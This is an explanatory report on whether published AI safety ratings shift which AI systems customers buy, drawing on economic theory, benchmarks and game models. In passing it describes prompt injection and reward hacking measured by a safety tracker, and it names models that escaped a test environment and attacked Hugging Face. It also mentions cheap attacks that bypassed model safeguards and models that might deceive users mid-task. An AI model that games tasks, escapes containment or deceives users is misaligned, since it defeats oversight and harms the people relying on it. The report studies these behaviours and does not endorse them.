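# Whether published safety ratings change which AI systems customers choose

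## What AI safety ratings are and how one could affect a purchase

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank that compares AI models or their developers on safety. Nonprofits, benchmarking firms, security companies and industry consortia now publish them. Some publishers want to embarrass developers into improving their practices, while others offer ratings to help customers choose.

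Whether customers use that help matters because it affects developers' incentives. If enough customers moved to the safer system, its developer would gain revenue and its rivals would lose it, so making systems safer would pay even where no law required it. If customers ignore a rating, it can influence developers only through other channels, such as regulators, investors, staff or embarrassment.

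Until recently, customers had little information for comparing the safety of AI models. Developers reported their models' capabilities on broadly the same public tests, but they had no similarly common set of tests for safety. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) set out to fill this gap by running one set of safety tests on many models.

### What the ratings grade

The existing ratings divide into grades of company conduct, scores of model behaviour, and certificates.

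Conduct grades cover a developer's policies, disclosures and governance. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The index grades companies rather than individual models, so Anthropic's C+ applies to every model it sells.

Behaviour scores come from giving a model prompts or tasks and counting what it does. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026), and Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker. MLCommons, a consortium known for its tests of computing speed, publishes an older benchmark called AILuminate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers RiskRubric, which Sima (2025) described in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*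 as a one-page report card for each model. RiskRubric also grades a developer's documentation and track record, so it is not purely a behaviour score.

A certificate is a third party's pass-or-fail judgment on whether a product or its maker meets a standard. Auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, but that certificate covers the organisation's procedures and provides little information about how a given model behaves. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, has published something closer to a pass mark for models, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) presents the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

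| Rating | What it grades | Who grades | Latest edition or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Conduct of nine companies, on 37 indicators | Seven outside experts, for the Future of Life Institute | Summer 2026: Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; Meta D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones, on five evaluations | Artificial Analysis | Launched 1 December 2026; the launch chart draws on 56 models |
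| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Misuse potential, safeguards and conduct of AI agents, on 17 benchmarks | Gray Swan, with NVIDIA for 12 of the benchmarks | Launched 1 December 2026; models from Anthropic and OpenAI cheat least on tasks, at 0.7% to 9.5% |
| AILuminate | Responses to hazardous prompts in 12 categories | MLCommons | Version 1.0 uses five grades, from Poor to Excellent |
| RiskRubric | Transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation of models | Cloud Security Alliance | August 2025 launch: grades from A to F for more than 40 models |

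### How the main scores come about

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence on each company from public documents, news reports and a voluntary company survey. Seven volunteer reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, use this evidence to give each company a letter grade in each of six domains. They grade against an absolute standard and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

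An indicator can be quite specific, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release and under what conditions. For Anthropic, the evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes an early model snapshot that the UK AI Security Institute received and access settings that stop Anthropic from storing what evaluators type.

Anthropic's overall score in Summer 2026 was 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, almost the same as in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The overall grade averages large differences between domains. Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing, but no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns control over much more powerful future systems.

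Disclosure counts for a lot in this method, with ten of the 37 indicators under information sharing alone. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. A low grade can therefore mean that a company's safety practices are poor or that it has not disclosed them, and a customer cannot easily tell which. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

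Artificial Analysis rates a model on its behaviour. It measures the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers, then combines them in a mean that gives refusals more weight. It includes the second rate because a model that refused every request would otherwise get the top score.

Suppose this were a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and a model that answered everything would score 33. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refused 95% and answered 80%. A chemistry publisher would notice a big difference between the last two, because the second would refuse twice as many legitimate questions. A buyer who sees only the composite score would miss this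 difference, so it would be better to look at both rates.

The paired design comes from FORTRESS, a test by the data company Scale AI that one of the five evaluations in the index adapts. Experts wrote more than 1,010 prompts designed to elicit dangerous help with weapons, terrorism or crime, and matched each with a benign counterpart. Scale AI's *Fortress* reports separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals, so readers can distinguish a safe and useful model from one that avoids risky answers only by refusing too much. The scores can also identify the worst combination, a model that helps with dangerous requests but refuses harmless ones.

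The first version of the Artificial Analysis index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) on its own machines without a separate safety filter. A business that added a good filter to an open-weight model might therefore get safer behaviour than the published score suggests.

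Gray Swan's benchmarks are broader and closer to the problems a business would have with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One benchmark measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Another measures reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well on a task without achieving the task's purpose. Gray Swan lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol among the models with the lowest reward-hacking rates.

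Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the other end of the range, with reward-hacking rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, it lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the most resistant models, with 2.3% of attacks succeeding, compared with 94.3% for an NVIDIA model. Google thus appears near both ends of the tracker, with different models on different tests, so this kind of data doesn't support a single verdict on whether Google is safe.

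Behaviour tests also become less useful as more products score well on them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that checks for both needless refusals and unsafe answers, and the lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. The lab marks both as saturated. This is bunching at the top, where most products hold the best grades, so a buyer learns very little from comparing them, however accurate the rating is. The AI Safety Index currently has the opposite problem, since even its best company gets a C+.

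### Why a good rating is not the same as alignment

Alignment is how reliably an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. None of the ratings measures alignment directly, though buyers could easily assume they do.

Refusing a harmful request is only one behaviour, and it matters only when a user openly asks for something harmful. A model could refuse every such request and still deceive its user in the middle of a long task. The refusal may also come from a separate filter that the developer placed in front of the model. Refusing harmful requests can also conflict with doing what the user intends. A model that did whatever its user intended would help a malicious user, so some refusals deliberately go against the user's intentions.

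Reward hacking is more relevant to safety, because it involves a system pursuing something other than the intended goal. But the published rate covers only a limited set of test scenarios. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, an Austrian newspaper report on the tracker, sets OpenAI's top place beside a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model at the top of the tracker is newer than those in the incident, but it shows how much can depend on situations that a test leaves out.

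Company policies are even less direct evidence of a system's safety, because they describe only what a developer says it will do. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Even a company that kept every promise might train a model with goals the company did not intend, because the methods for preventing this are immature.

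Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product. Alignment is a good example. A customer soon notices if a model is slow or writes badly, but a model that has behaved well for months may still behave badly in some rare situation that has not yet come up. Ratings can therefore give customers information that they cannot get from experience, but for the same reason customers have no easy way to find out when a rating is wrong.

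### Four kinds of customer

Individual users pick a chatbot or an app, often a free one. A rating would reach them most easily as a label, meaning a rating or warning on the product or where people buy it. The ratings in the table are mainly on their publishers' websites, so an individual has to look for them or come across a news story about them.

Developers who buy model access build products on someone else's model and pay based on use. They tend to know the technical terms and can often try a rival model with modest changes to their software. Their interest in safety is mixed because successful prompt injections hurt their users and reputation, but so do needless refusals, which make a product look broken.

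In enterprises, the person who approves a model is usually not the person who uses it. Sima describes engineers waiting while security staff try to decide whether they can trust a model with company data, and RiskRubric is meant for those staff. They could naturally use it to exclude every model below a minimum grade, then let other departments choose among the rest on price and quality. The rating would then affect purchases only through whether a model meets that minimum. Evidence on procurement is needed to establish how far enterprises work this way.

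Governments also buy AI systems, and they can regulate what they buy. They may not prefer the systems with higher safety ratings. The Straits Times mentions a Pentagon ban on Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, although Anthropic has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index. A defence ministry may see a developer's limits on military use as a defect.

### From publication to purchase

A rating can change what someone buys only if the buyer sees it, understands it, believes it, cares about what it measures, and has an acceptable alternative. If three in five of the remaining buyers got past each step, only about 8 in 100 would get past all five (0.6^5 ≈ 0.078), and some of those would have bought the safer product anyway.

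Whether a customer sees a rating depends partly on timing. News coverage appears the day the rating is published, but a company might renew its contract eight months later.

The ratings are harder to understand than their letter grades suggest. Two are called a Safety Index, but one rates how companies behave and the other rates how models answer. An F from the Future of Life Institute would mean something different from an F from RiskRubric. It is also unclear how customers should interpret a top grade of C+. One may conclude that Anthropic is the sensible choice, and another that all the companies are failing and the differences hardly matter.

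Buyers' trust in a rating depends on who produces it and who pays for it. Gray Swan evaluates models privately for AI developers, which gives it expertise but also an interest in keeping those clients. It says that it funds the public tracker itself, keeps editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. NVIDIA helped to develop most of the tracker's benchmarks, and it also makes models that such ratings cover. With Microsoft, it developed the risk categories in the Artificial Analysis index, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports. The very poor prompt-injection result for one NVIDIA model is some evidence that the partnership has not made the ratings lenient, though a sceptical buyer might want more. Benchmarks also have a technical weakness, which the leaders of MLCommons acknowledge in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing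 a Benchmark for AI Safety*: a model can do well on benchmark data it has trained on and then perform badly elsewhere.

Whether a buyer cares about a harm depends largely on who would suffer it. A hijacked agent that leaks a company's files harms the company that bought it, whereas a model that helps a stranger build a weapon causes third-party harm, meaning harm to people other than the buyer. A buyer's willingness to pay, the most they would spend on a product or one of its features, may well be higher for a product that avoids the first kind of harm but no higher for one that avoids the second. A rating that combines the two may therefore get a weak response even from customers who worry a good deal about their own security.

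Finally, the buyer needs a suitable alternative. Organisations that must run a model on their own computers cannot replace it with one available only as an online service. They face a trade-off between running the model themselves and choosing a safer one, because open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Price and capability narrow the choice further.

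A rating can also lead some customers to choose a less safe system. FAR.AI found that attacks that reliably bypassed safeguards cost less than $300 to discover on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, while the same search found none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that someone refused by one model can turn to another. Public rankings of safeguards are useful to such people and to the much larger number of harmless customers who want a model that refuses less.

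### Demand response and producer response

The demand response to a rating is how its publication changes what customers buy. The producer response is how being rated leads a company to change its product or the way it presents the product. The two are easy to confuse because either can make the average product in use safer.

In a hypothetical market with two developers, the larger has 60% of all use and its system causes 10 harmful incidents per thousand tasks, while the smaller has 40% and its system causes 2. The market average is 6.8 incidents per thousand tasks. If a safety rating persuades customers to move 10% of all use from the larger developer to the smaller, the average falls to 6.0. If the rating instead leads the larger developer to halve its incident rate and no customers move, the average falls further, to 3.8. In that second case, researchers who looked only at market shares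 would conclude that the rating had failed.

The two can also influence each other. A developer may improve its product because it expects to lose customers otherwise, in which case the threat of losing them prompts the change and hardly shows in the sales figures. Or it may act for reasons unrelated to customers, such as protecting its standing with regulators and recruits. The phrase "how its maker presents it" covers less welcome changes too, such as publishing more documents or tuning a model to the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

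Raters differ in how much they rely on each of these effects. Artificial Analysis wants to help users and decision-makers choose suitable models, so it relies on ratings changing demand. The Future of Life Institute speaks of "reputational pressure", and the MLCommons leaders expect systems to get safer once developers measure them against common objectives, so both rely mainly on ratings changing what producers do. According to Heute, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes for a "race to the top", which either effect could produce.

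### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use economic theory to work out the conditions under which a rating should change what customers choose, but not how often those conditions hold. In experiments, they can isolate a label's effect because they decide who sees it. But many of these experiments ask people to choose without paying, so the results are subject to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when they have to pay.

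Field experiments avoid that problem. These are randomised trials among real customers who spend their own money, usually on something cheap such as coffee. For larger purchases, researchers mostly depend on natural experiments, which use a law, error or rule change that affects some products or buyers and not others. Cars, restaurants, appliances, hospitals and investment funds have all had ratings for long enough to make such comparisons possible. This evidence applies less directly to AI, because a crash rating protects the person who buys the car, and a customer can judge a restaurant meal in a way that nobody can judge alignment.

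Evidence from business procurement is closer to how large AI contracts are made, though a line in a purchasing policy does not prove that the policy ever changed a decision. Adoption records show real choices between AI systems, but they rarely isolate the effect of a safety rating, because a model's price, capabilities and news coverage tend to change at about the same time as its rating.

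## Economic theory of when ratings change demand

### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

The economic case for publishing ratings starts with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars. The paper takes used cars as its example to show how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the Nobel prize Akerlof shared, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

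In an invented example, half of the AI systems on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe system is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 8 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 4 and costs 3. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 7. At that price the suppliers of safe systems lose 1 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 4 or less. The market loses its most valuable trades, because a safe system is worth 2 more than it costs to supply and an unsafe one only 1 more.

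An accurate rating would solve this problem, because buyers would pay up to 10 for a system they knew to be safe. The market doesn't always collapse without a rating. If three quarters of the systems were safe, buyers would pay up to 8.5 and the safe suppliers would stay, though they couldn't charge as much as they could with an accurate rating.

In AI the damage would probably take a different form, with companies staying in the market but cutting their safety work. A developer does most of that work before the first sale, so if it earns nothing extra, the developer can cut it and go on selling.

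### Why good sellers might disclose on their own

The obvious remedy for the owner of a good car is to prove that it is good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that this can lead nearly all sellers to disclose their quality, a process economists call unravelling.

In a hypothetical market, five developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test. Each knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all five were silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, so the developers at 90 and 70 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 30 from the three silent developers, which gives the one at 50 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer at 30 publishes as well. Only the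 developer at 10 has nothing to gain, and buyers correctly infer its score from its silence.

If AI developers behaved like this, independent ratings would add little. The AI Safety Index offers only weak support for the idea. The four companies that ignored its survey are all among the five with the lowest grades, but not responding itself lowers a company's grade. Expert reviewers also drew the conclusion from the companies' silence, whereas customers may never notice that a result is missing.

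In practice, sellers often don't disclose quality. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research on why they don't and on whether governments should require disclosure. Unravelling depends on several assumptions, most of which fit the AI market poorly.

Buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence only if sellers know their own quality. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned that safety may be extremely hard to measure, even for people who understand a system's technical details. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers are known to be uninformed, silence no longer reliably indicates poor quality. A developer with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

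Disclosure also has to be cheap and believable, and buyers have to agree on which products are better. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) found that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a high-quality firm may prefer to reveal nothing, even when disclosure is free. A high refusal rate is a plausible AI example. A bank might like it, but a novelist who wants help with a murder scene might choose another system, so the developer could reasonably decide not to advertise the rate.

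Outside raters can publish what developers withhold, but Dranove and Jin ask whether certifiers report accurately and without bias. According to Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, certification can make a market worse off overall if it is costly or quite imperfect. Buyers think less of every product without a certificate, which can drive out good producers that lack one. A small developer with a safe model but no money for an audit could be driven out this way.

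### What buyers can check for themselves

Ratings add the most information when buyers can learn little on their own. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search attributes, which a buyer can check before buying, such as a sofa's colour, from experience attributes, which a buyer learns about only through use, such as the taste of a tinned soup. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes, which a buyer cannot easily judge even after use, such as whether a repair was necessary.

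AI safety has attributes of all three types. A developer's data-retention terms and whether it has published a safety policy are search attributes, since a customer can check them before signing. Needless refusals and frequent mistakes are experience attributes, since anyone who uses the system for a month will run into them. Credence attributes include alignment and, for most customers, resistance to attacks that nobody has yet tried on them.

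The rarer a harm is, the less customers can learn about it from their own use. Suppose that one system does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and a rival does so in 1 of every 100,000. Among customers who each run 1,000 tasks, about 90% of the first system's users and 99% of the second's will see no harm (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905 and 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.990), even though the first system causes harm ten times as often. Only someone who pools the records of many customers, or tests on a large scale, could tell the two systems apart.

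How much buyers can check for themselves depends on their resources. A large company can pay specialists to attack a model before it signs a contract, and so learn things that an individual user would have to take on trust. Individuals and small firms should therefore learn the most from ratings, but they are also the least able to judge whether a rating is any good.

### How far attentive buyers can move a market

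Even a rating that buyers believe may have only a small effect on sales. Economists often model choices between products by giving each one a utility, a number for how much buyers value it, and assuming that individual tastes vary around that number. In the most common version, if product A's utility exceeds product B's by d, a buyer chooses A with probability 1/(1+e^-d), so the two products split the market equally when d is zero.

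In this example with invented numbers, AI systems A and B are equally good and cost the same, but A gets a better safety rating. For buyers who pay attention to the rating, this adds 0.4 units of utility, so they choose A with probability 1/(1+e^-0.4), or about 60%. If only 13% of buyers are attentive and the rest split evenly, A's market share is 0.13 × 59.9% + 0.87 × 50%, or about 51.3%.

Now suppose B is more capable and every buyer notices. The table gives A's share for three sizes of B's advantage. The last column covers threshold use, in which buyers reject any system below a minimum rating and otherwise ignore ratings. In that column, 13% of buyers set a minimum that A meets and B does not.

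| B's capability advantage | Nobody uses the rating | 13% weigh it | Everyone weighs it | 13% exclude B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 51.3% | 59.9% | 56.5% |
| 0.8 units | 31.0% | 32.2% | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| 3 units | 4.7% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 17.1% |

When A's rival has a capability advantage of 0.8 units, the rating still raises A's market share by a little over one percentage point, but that share remains below a third. A would stay behind even if every buyer weighed the rating. When the advantage is 3 units, the rating barely changes A's share. Safety ratings should therefore affect demand most when rivals are close in capability, and less when one developer has just released a much better model.

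A rating affects demand far more when buyers use it to exclude systems than when they weigh it against other qualities. When B leads by 0.8 units, A gains as much from 13% of buyers refusing to consider B as it would from every buyer giving the rating some weight. A few large organisations that require a minimum rating could therefore affect demand more than millions of users with a mild preference for higher-rated systems.

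Even a small effect can be valuable. In a market with annual sales of $10 billion, 1.3 percentage points of market share is worth about $130 million, which would pay for a good deal of safety research. But researchers would struggle to distinguish a change of that size from the shifts that new models and price cuts cause.

### Games between users, developers and raters

The choice model takes each product's safety as given. A network of researchers centred on Teesside University in England has built games in which developers also decide how safe to be, and users' behaviour affects that decision. The three games below share several authors. All three use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy whoever is doing better and does not require them to calculate perfectly.

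*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who adopt or refuse an AI system, developers who build it safely or unsafely, and regulators who enforce the rules or neglect them. In the main simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe system and gains less, or even loses, from an unsafe one. A developer gains 4 if the user adopts, loses 0.5 if it builds safely, and loses 1.5 if an effective regulator catches it building unsafely. The regulator's funding, also 4, depends on adoption.

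In the basic game, regulators have no reason to enforce safety rules, because enforcement costs money and they receive the same funding without it. Developers then have no reason to be safe. This changes when users adopt AI systems only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding of 4, so enforcement is worthwhile if it costs 0.5, and safe development spreads. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator would spend more than adoption brings in, and Alalawi and colleagues found that users' attention to reputation was no longer enough to make safe development spread.

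However, these users judge the regulator and have no rating of the developer. They also cannot switch to a competing system, which Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models something closer to a safety rating by adding commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate developers and advise users. If the commentators investigate properly, a safe developer earns 3.5 from each user who follows their advice (4 in revenue minus 0.5 for safety), and an unsafe developer earns nothing. Safe development then spreads even if regulators do nothing.

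But commentators have to find investigation worth the cost. The alternative is to guess and hope to be right. Investigation pays better than guessing when

y × p × (b + c) > k,

where y is the share of users who follow the advice, p is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the reputation a commentator gains from being right, c is the reputation lost from being wrong, and k is the cost of investigating. Take p = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and k = 0.5, which are all values that Balabanova and colleagues use. Investigation then pays only if more than half of users follow the advice. If it costs 5, the two reputational stakes must add up to more than 10 even when everyone follows. When the stakes were low in the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

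Careful rating is financially worthwhile only once a rater has an audience, but users have little reason to consult ratings until they are done carefully. A rater with charitable funding can do careful work before it has an audience, because it does not rely on its audience to cover its costs.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with the same developer and pay each time they check on it. Some users always check, and stop using a system after they find it unsafe. Others switch to occasional checks after several safe rounds. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe development was 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5, so the incentive to develop safely had to come mostly from users.

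In the model, developers came to build safe systems when checking cost users little. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a user gains from a safe system, the market went through cycles in which users stopped checking once developers built safe systems, developers switched to unsafe ones, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, users mostly adopted systems without checking, developers exploited this by building unsafe ones, and adoption collapsed.

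In that game, safety also becomes the more profitable choice for developers when only about 11% of users always check, even if everyone else adopts without checking. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who always checks and leaves after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from either.

In the choice model, the 13% of buyers who are attentive hardly matter because they only lean towards the safer product. They raise its developer's market share from 50% to 51.3%, which increases revenue by about 2.6%. That would not cover the cost of safety in the game, which is an eighth of the developer's revenue. The vigilant users in the game have more influence because they always discover an unsafe system and then abandon it completely. Individual chatbot users probably resemble the buyers in the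 choice model, while a company with a strict purchasing rule is closer to the vigilant users in the game.

All these payoffs are assumptions, so the games are better evidence about which conditions matter than about how AI companies will behave. A good public rating makes developers easier to check, which helps in each version where users rely on information about developers. But Bashir and colleagues conclude that lasting safety with wide adoption also requires penalties larger than the extra cost of building safely. Without such penalties, a developer can profit from cheating once nearly everyone trusts it.

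### Could markets govern AI?

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make a broader case for using financial incentives alongside regulation. They start from companies' reluctance to adopt AI whose risks they cannot measure, and write the value of an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ,

where E is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it could vary) and λ is the buyer's dislike of risk.

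Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a powerful but erratic system has E = 100 and σ = 60, and a steadier rival has E = 90 and σ = 20. A cautious company with λ = 0.5 values them at 70 and 80 and buys the steadier one. A company with λ = 0.1 values them at 94 and 88 and buys the erratic one. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that λ is low during periods of hype. If they are right, buyers' caution would be less reliable at those times. The returns in the formula are the buyer's own, so harm to other people counts only if someone makes the buyer pay for it.

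Their proposal depends less on individual users than on insurers, auditors, purchasing departments and investors, who can employ people to read technical disclosures. Insurance is perhaps the most promising route, because insurers can base premiums on ratings. They describe commercial property owners who made improvements, such as new roofs, after insurers raised premiums. Similarly, a company that paid a lower premium for using a better-rated model would have a reason to choose that model even if it didn't understand the rating.

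Another of their examples, Zoom, is weaker support for the idea that customers reward safety. Zoom hired outside security firms and introduced end-to-end encryption after critics found weaknesses in its video calls. This example shows the company responding to critics during the pandemic, when use of Zoom was soaring.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a larger role for the state in *Regulatory Markets*. Governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete for their business. Companies would have to buy this oversight even if their customers did not care about safety.

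Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, are more doubtful about market pressure. They say it works under certain conditions. The company must know how safe its product is, and customers must find out too, either before release or from the harm that follows. Customers must prefer safer products enough to reject unsafe ones or pay less for them. The company must also expect to keep selling to them long enough for a damaged reputation to hurt it.

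Ratings mainly improve customers' knowledge, though developers may also learn something about their own models from them. They are less useful if the evidence would come only from an irreversible accident. They would also have little influence on a developer that expected one sudden advance to put it years ahead of its rivals, because it could gain so much from the lead that customers' later reactions would hardly matter.

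Askell and colleagues worry most about races, in which one company cuts safety work to release its product sooner and its rivals do the same to keep up. They present this as a pessimistic scenario that assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first. Ratings alone might not prevent such a race. In the choice model, a capability improvement worth 0.4 units affects every buyer and raises a developer's share from 50% to about 60%. A better safety rating worth the same amount affects only the attentive 13% of buyers and raises the share to 51.3%. A developer interested only in market share would therefore choose the safety work only if it cost less than about an eighth as much as the capability work.

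## Why buyers pay little for safety that protects other people

A buyer can give little weight to a safety rating they have noticed, understood and believed, because much of the safety it measures protects other people.

### Who bears the harm

The argument has two premises: buyers pay to avoid harm that they would bear themselves or that they care about for other people's sake, and much of the harm from misused or misaligned AI systems falls on people who did not buy them. If both are true, buyers will pay less for a safer system than its safety is worth to society, even with a perfect rating, because the rating doesn't change who is harmed.

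The first premise is hard to dispute, since it allows for buyers who care about others. The second premise holds for misuse by strangers but not for an agent that leaks its owner's files. Buyers and other people share many harms. If a company's agent leaks customers' medical records, for example, the customers bear much of the harm and the company bears some.

Economists call uncompensated harm to third parties an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists privacy loss, misuse and catastrophic risk among the potential externalities of AI. It also cautions that these harms are hard to estimate before they happen, so any figure for the share that falls on third parties is partly a guess.

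The argument can be written as a formula:

willingness to pay = Δp × H × (s + a(1 − s)),

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm in money, s is the share of it that the buyer bears, and a is the weight the buyer gives to a dollar of harm to others compared with a dollar of their own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safer system reduces the probability of a $10 million accident by 1 in 10,000. The reduction is worth $1,000 to society. If the buyer would bear 5% of the harm and gives harm to others a tenth of the weight of harm to themselves, they will value the reduction at 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.145 of its worth to society, and so will pay at most $145 for it. If the safer system costs $300 more, the buyer will choose the less safe one, even though the safer one would leave society $700 better off.

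### How liability raises the buyer's share

Liability law can make buyers pay for harm to others, which raises s, the share of the harm that the buyer bears. If a court would make this buyer pay for half the harm to others, s rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. The table shows what the same $1,000 improvement is then worth to buyers who care about others to different degrees.

| Buyer's share of the harm | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
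|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, with no liability | $50 | $145 | $525 |
| 52.5%, with liability for half of the harm to others | $525 | $573 | $763 |
| 100%, with full liability | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A buyer who cares only about themselves but is liable for half of the harm to others will pay $525 for safety, the same amount as a buyer with no liability who cares half as much about others as about themselves. Lawmakers can therefore get the same result by imposing liability, without making buyers care more about others.

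Legal liability makes buyers account for the full harm to other people only if they can pay for it. A firm with $1 million in assets that causes $10 million of harm can lose at most a tenth of that amount, whatever a court orders, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Insurance also weakens the incentive to choose a safer system if the premium is the same for every system.

If the developer is liable instead, it has to recover its expected damages through its prices. A less safe system would then cost more, so even buyers who looked only at price would have a reason to avoid it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which fines on firms cover some of the harm and consumers bear the rest. Counting the harm that consumers bear does not always raise the best level of safety investment. More investment makes each unit of output safer, but it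 can also lead firms to produce more, and accidents rise with output.

### One customer among many

The formula also assumes that buying the safer system makes harm less likely. This is reasonable when the harm would come from the buyer's own use, such as an agent leaking files, but less so when the danger comes from a system existing at all, because one customer's purchase hardly changes whether a developer builds it.

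Suppose an accident would cost ten million customers $100,000 each, or $1 trillion in total, and its probability would fall by 1 in 1,000 if they all bought a safer system. If they all switched, each would gain $100 in expected value. But if each purchase contributes equally, one customer's purchase reduces their own expected loss by only a thousandth of a cent. Nearly all of the $100 benefit from each purchase goes to the other customers, so a self-interested customer would pay almost nothing for the added safety, even though customers as a group bear all of the harm.

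Each customer's choice makes a difference on average, though some customers may conclude that it makes none at all. If a developer would change course only after losing 10,000 customers, each of them might have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of tipping the decision. Tipping it would have the effect of 10,000 purchases, so each purchase still has, on average, about the effect of one purchase.

But market prices can reduce that effect, which Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024) call dampening in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*. When one person stops buying a harmful product, its price falls slightly and other people buy more of it. In a simple market where supply and demand are equally sensitive to price, total sales fall by only half a unit for every unit that a person gives up. Dampening gives even a buyer who cares about strangers as much as themselves less reason to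 abstain. It could be strong in AI while computing capacity is scarce, because when one customer leaves, the developer could sell that capacity to someone else.

In a survey, Kaufmann and colleagues found that most consumers thought in terms of consequences and on average believed in dampening, but that many failed to anticipate it. In their model, consumers who overlook dampening behave more responsibly when there is only one good to consider, but may behave less responsibly when there are several goods and buying one affects the markets for the others. Some of the demand for safer AI could therefore come from customers who overestimate their own influence.

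### Laboratory markets with a harmed outsider

Researchers can measure the weight that buyers give to others. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. In their Swiss study, many consumers and firms persistently avoided the harmful product, and the responsible one sold at a higher price. Many people therefore give some weight to others, even in a market.

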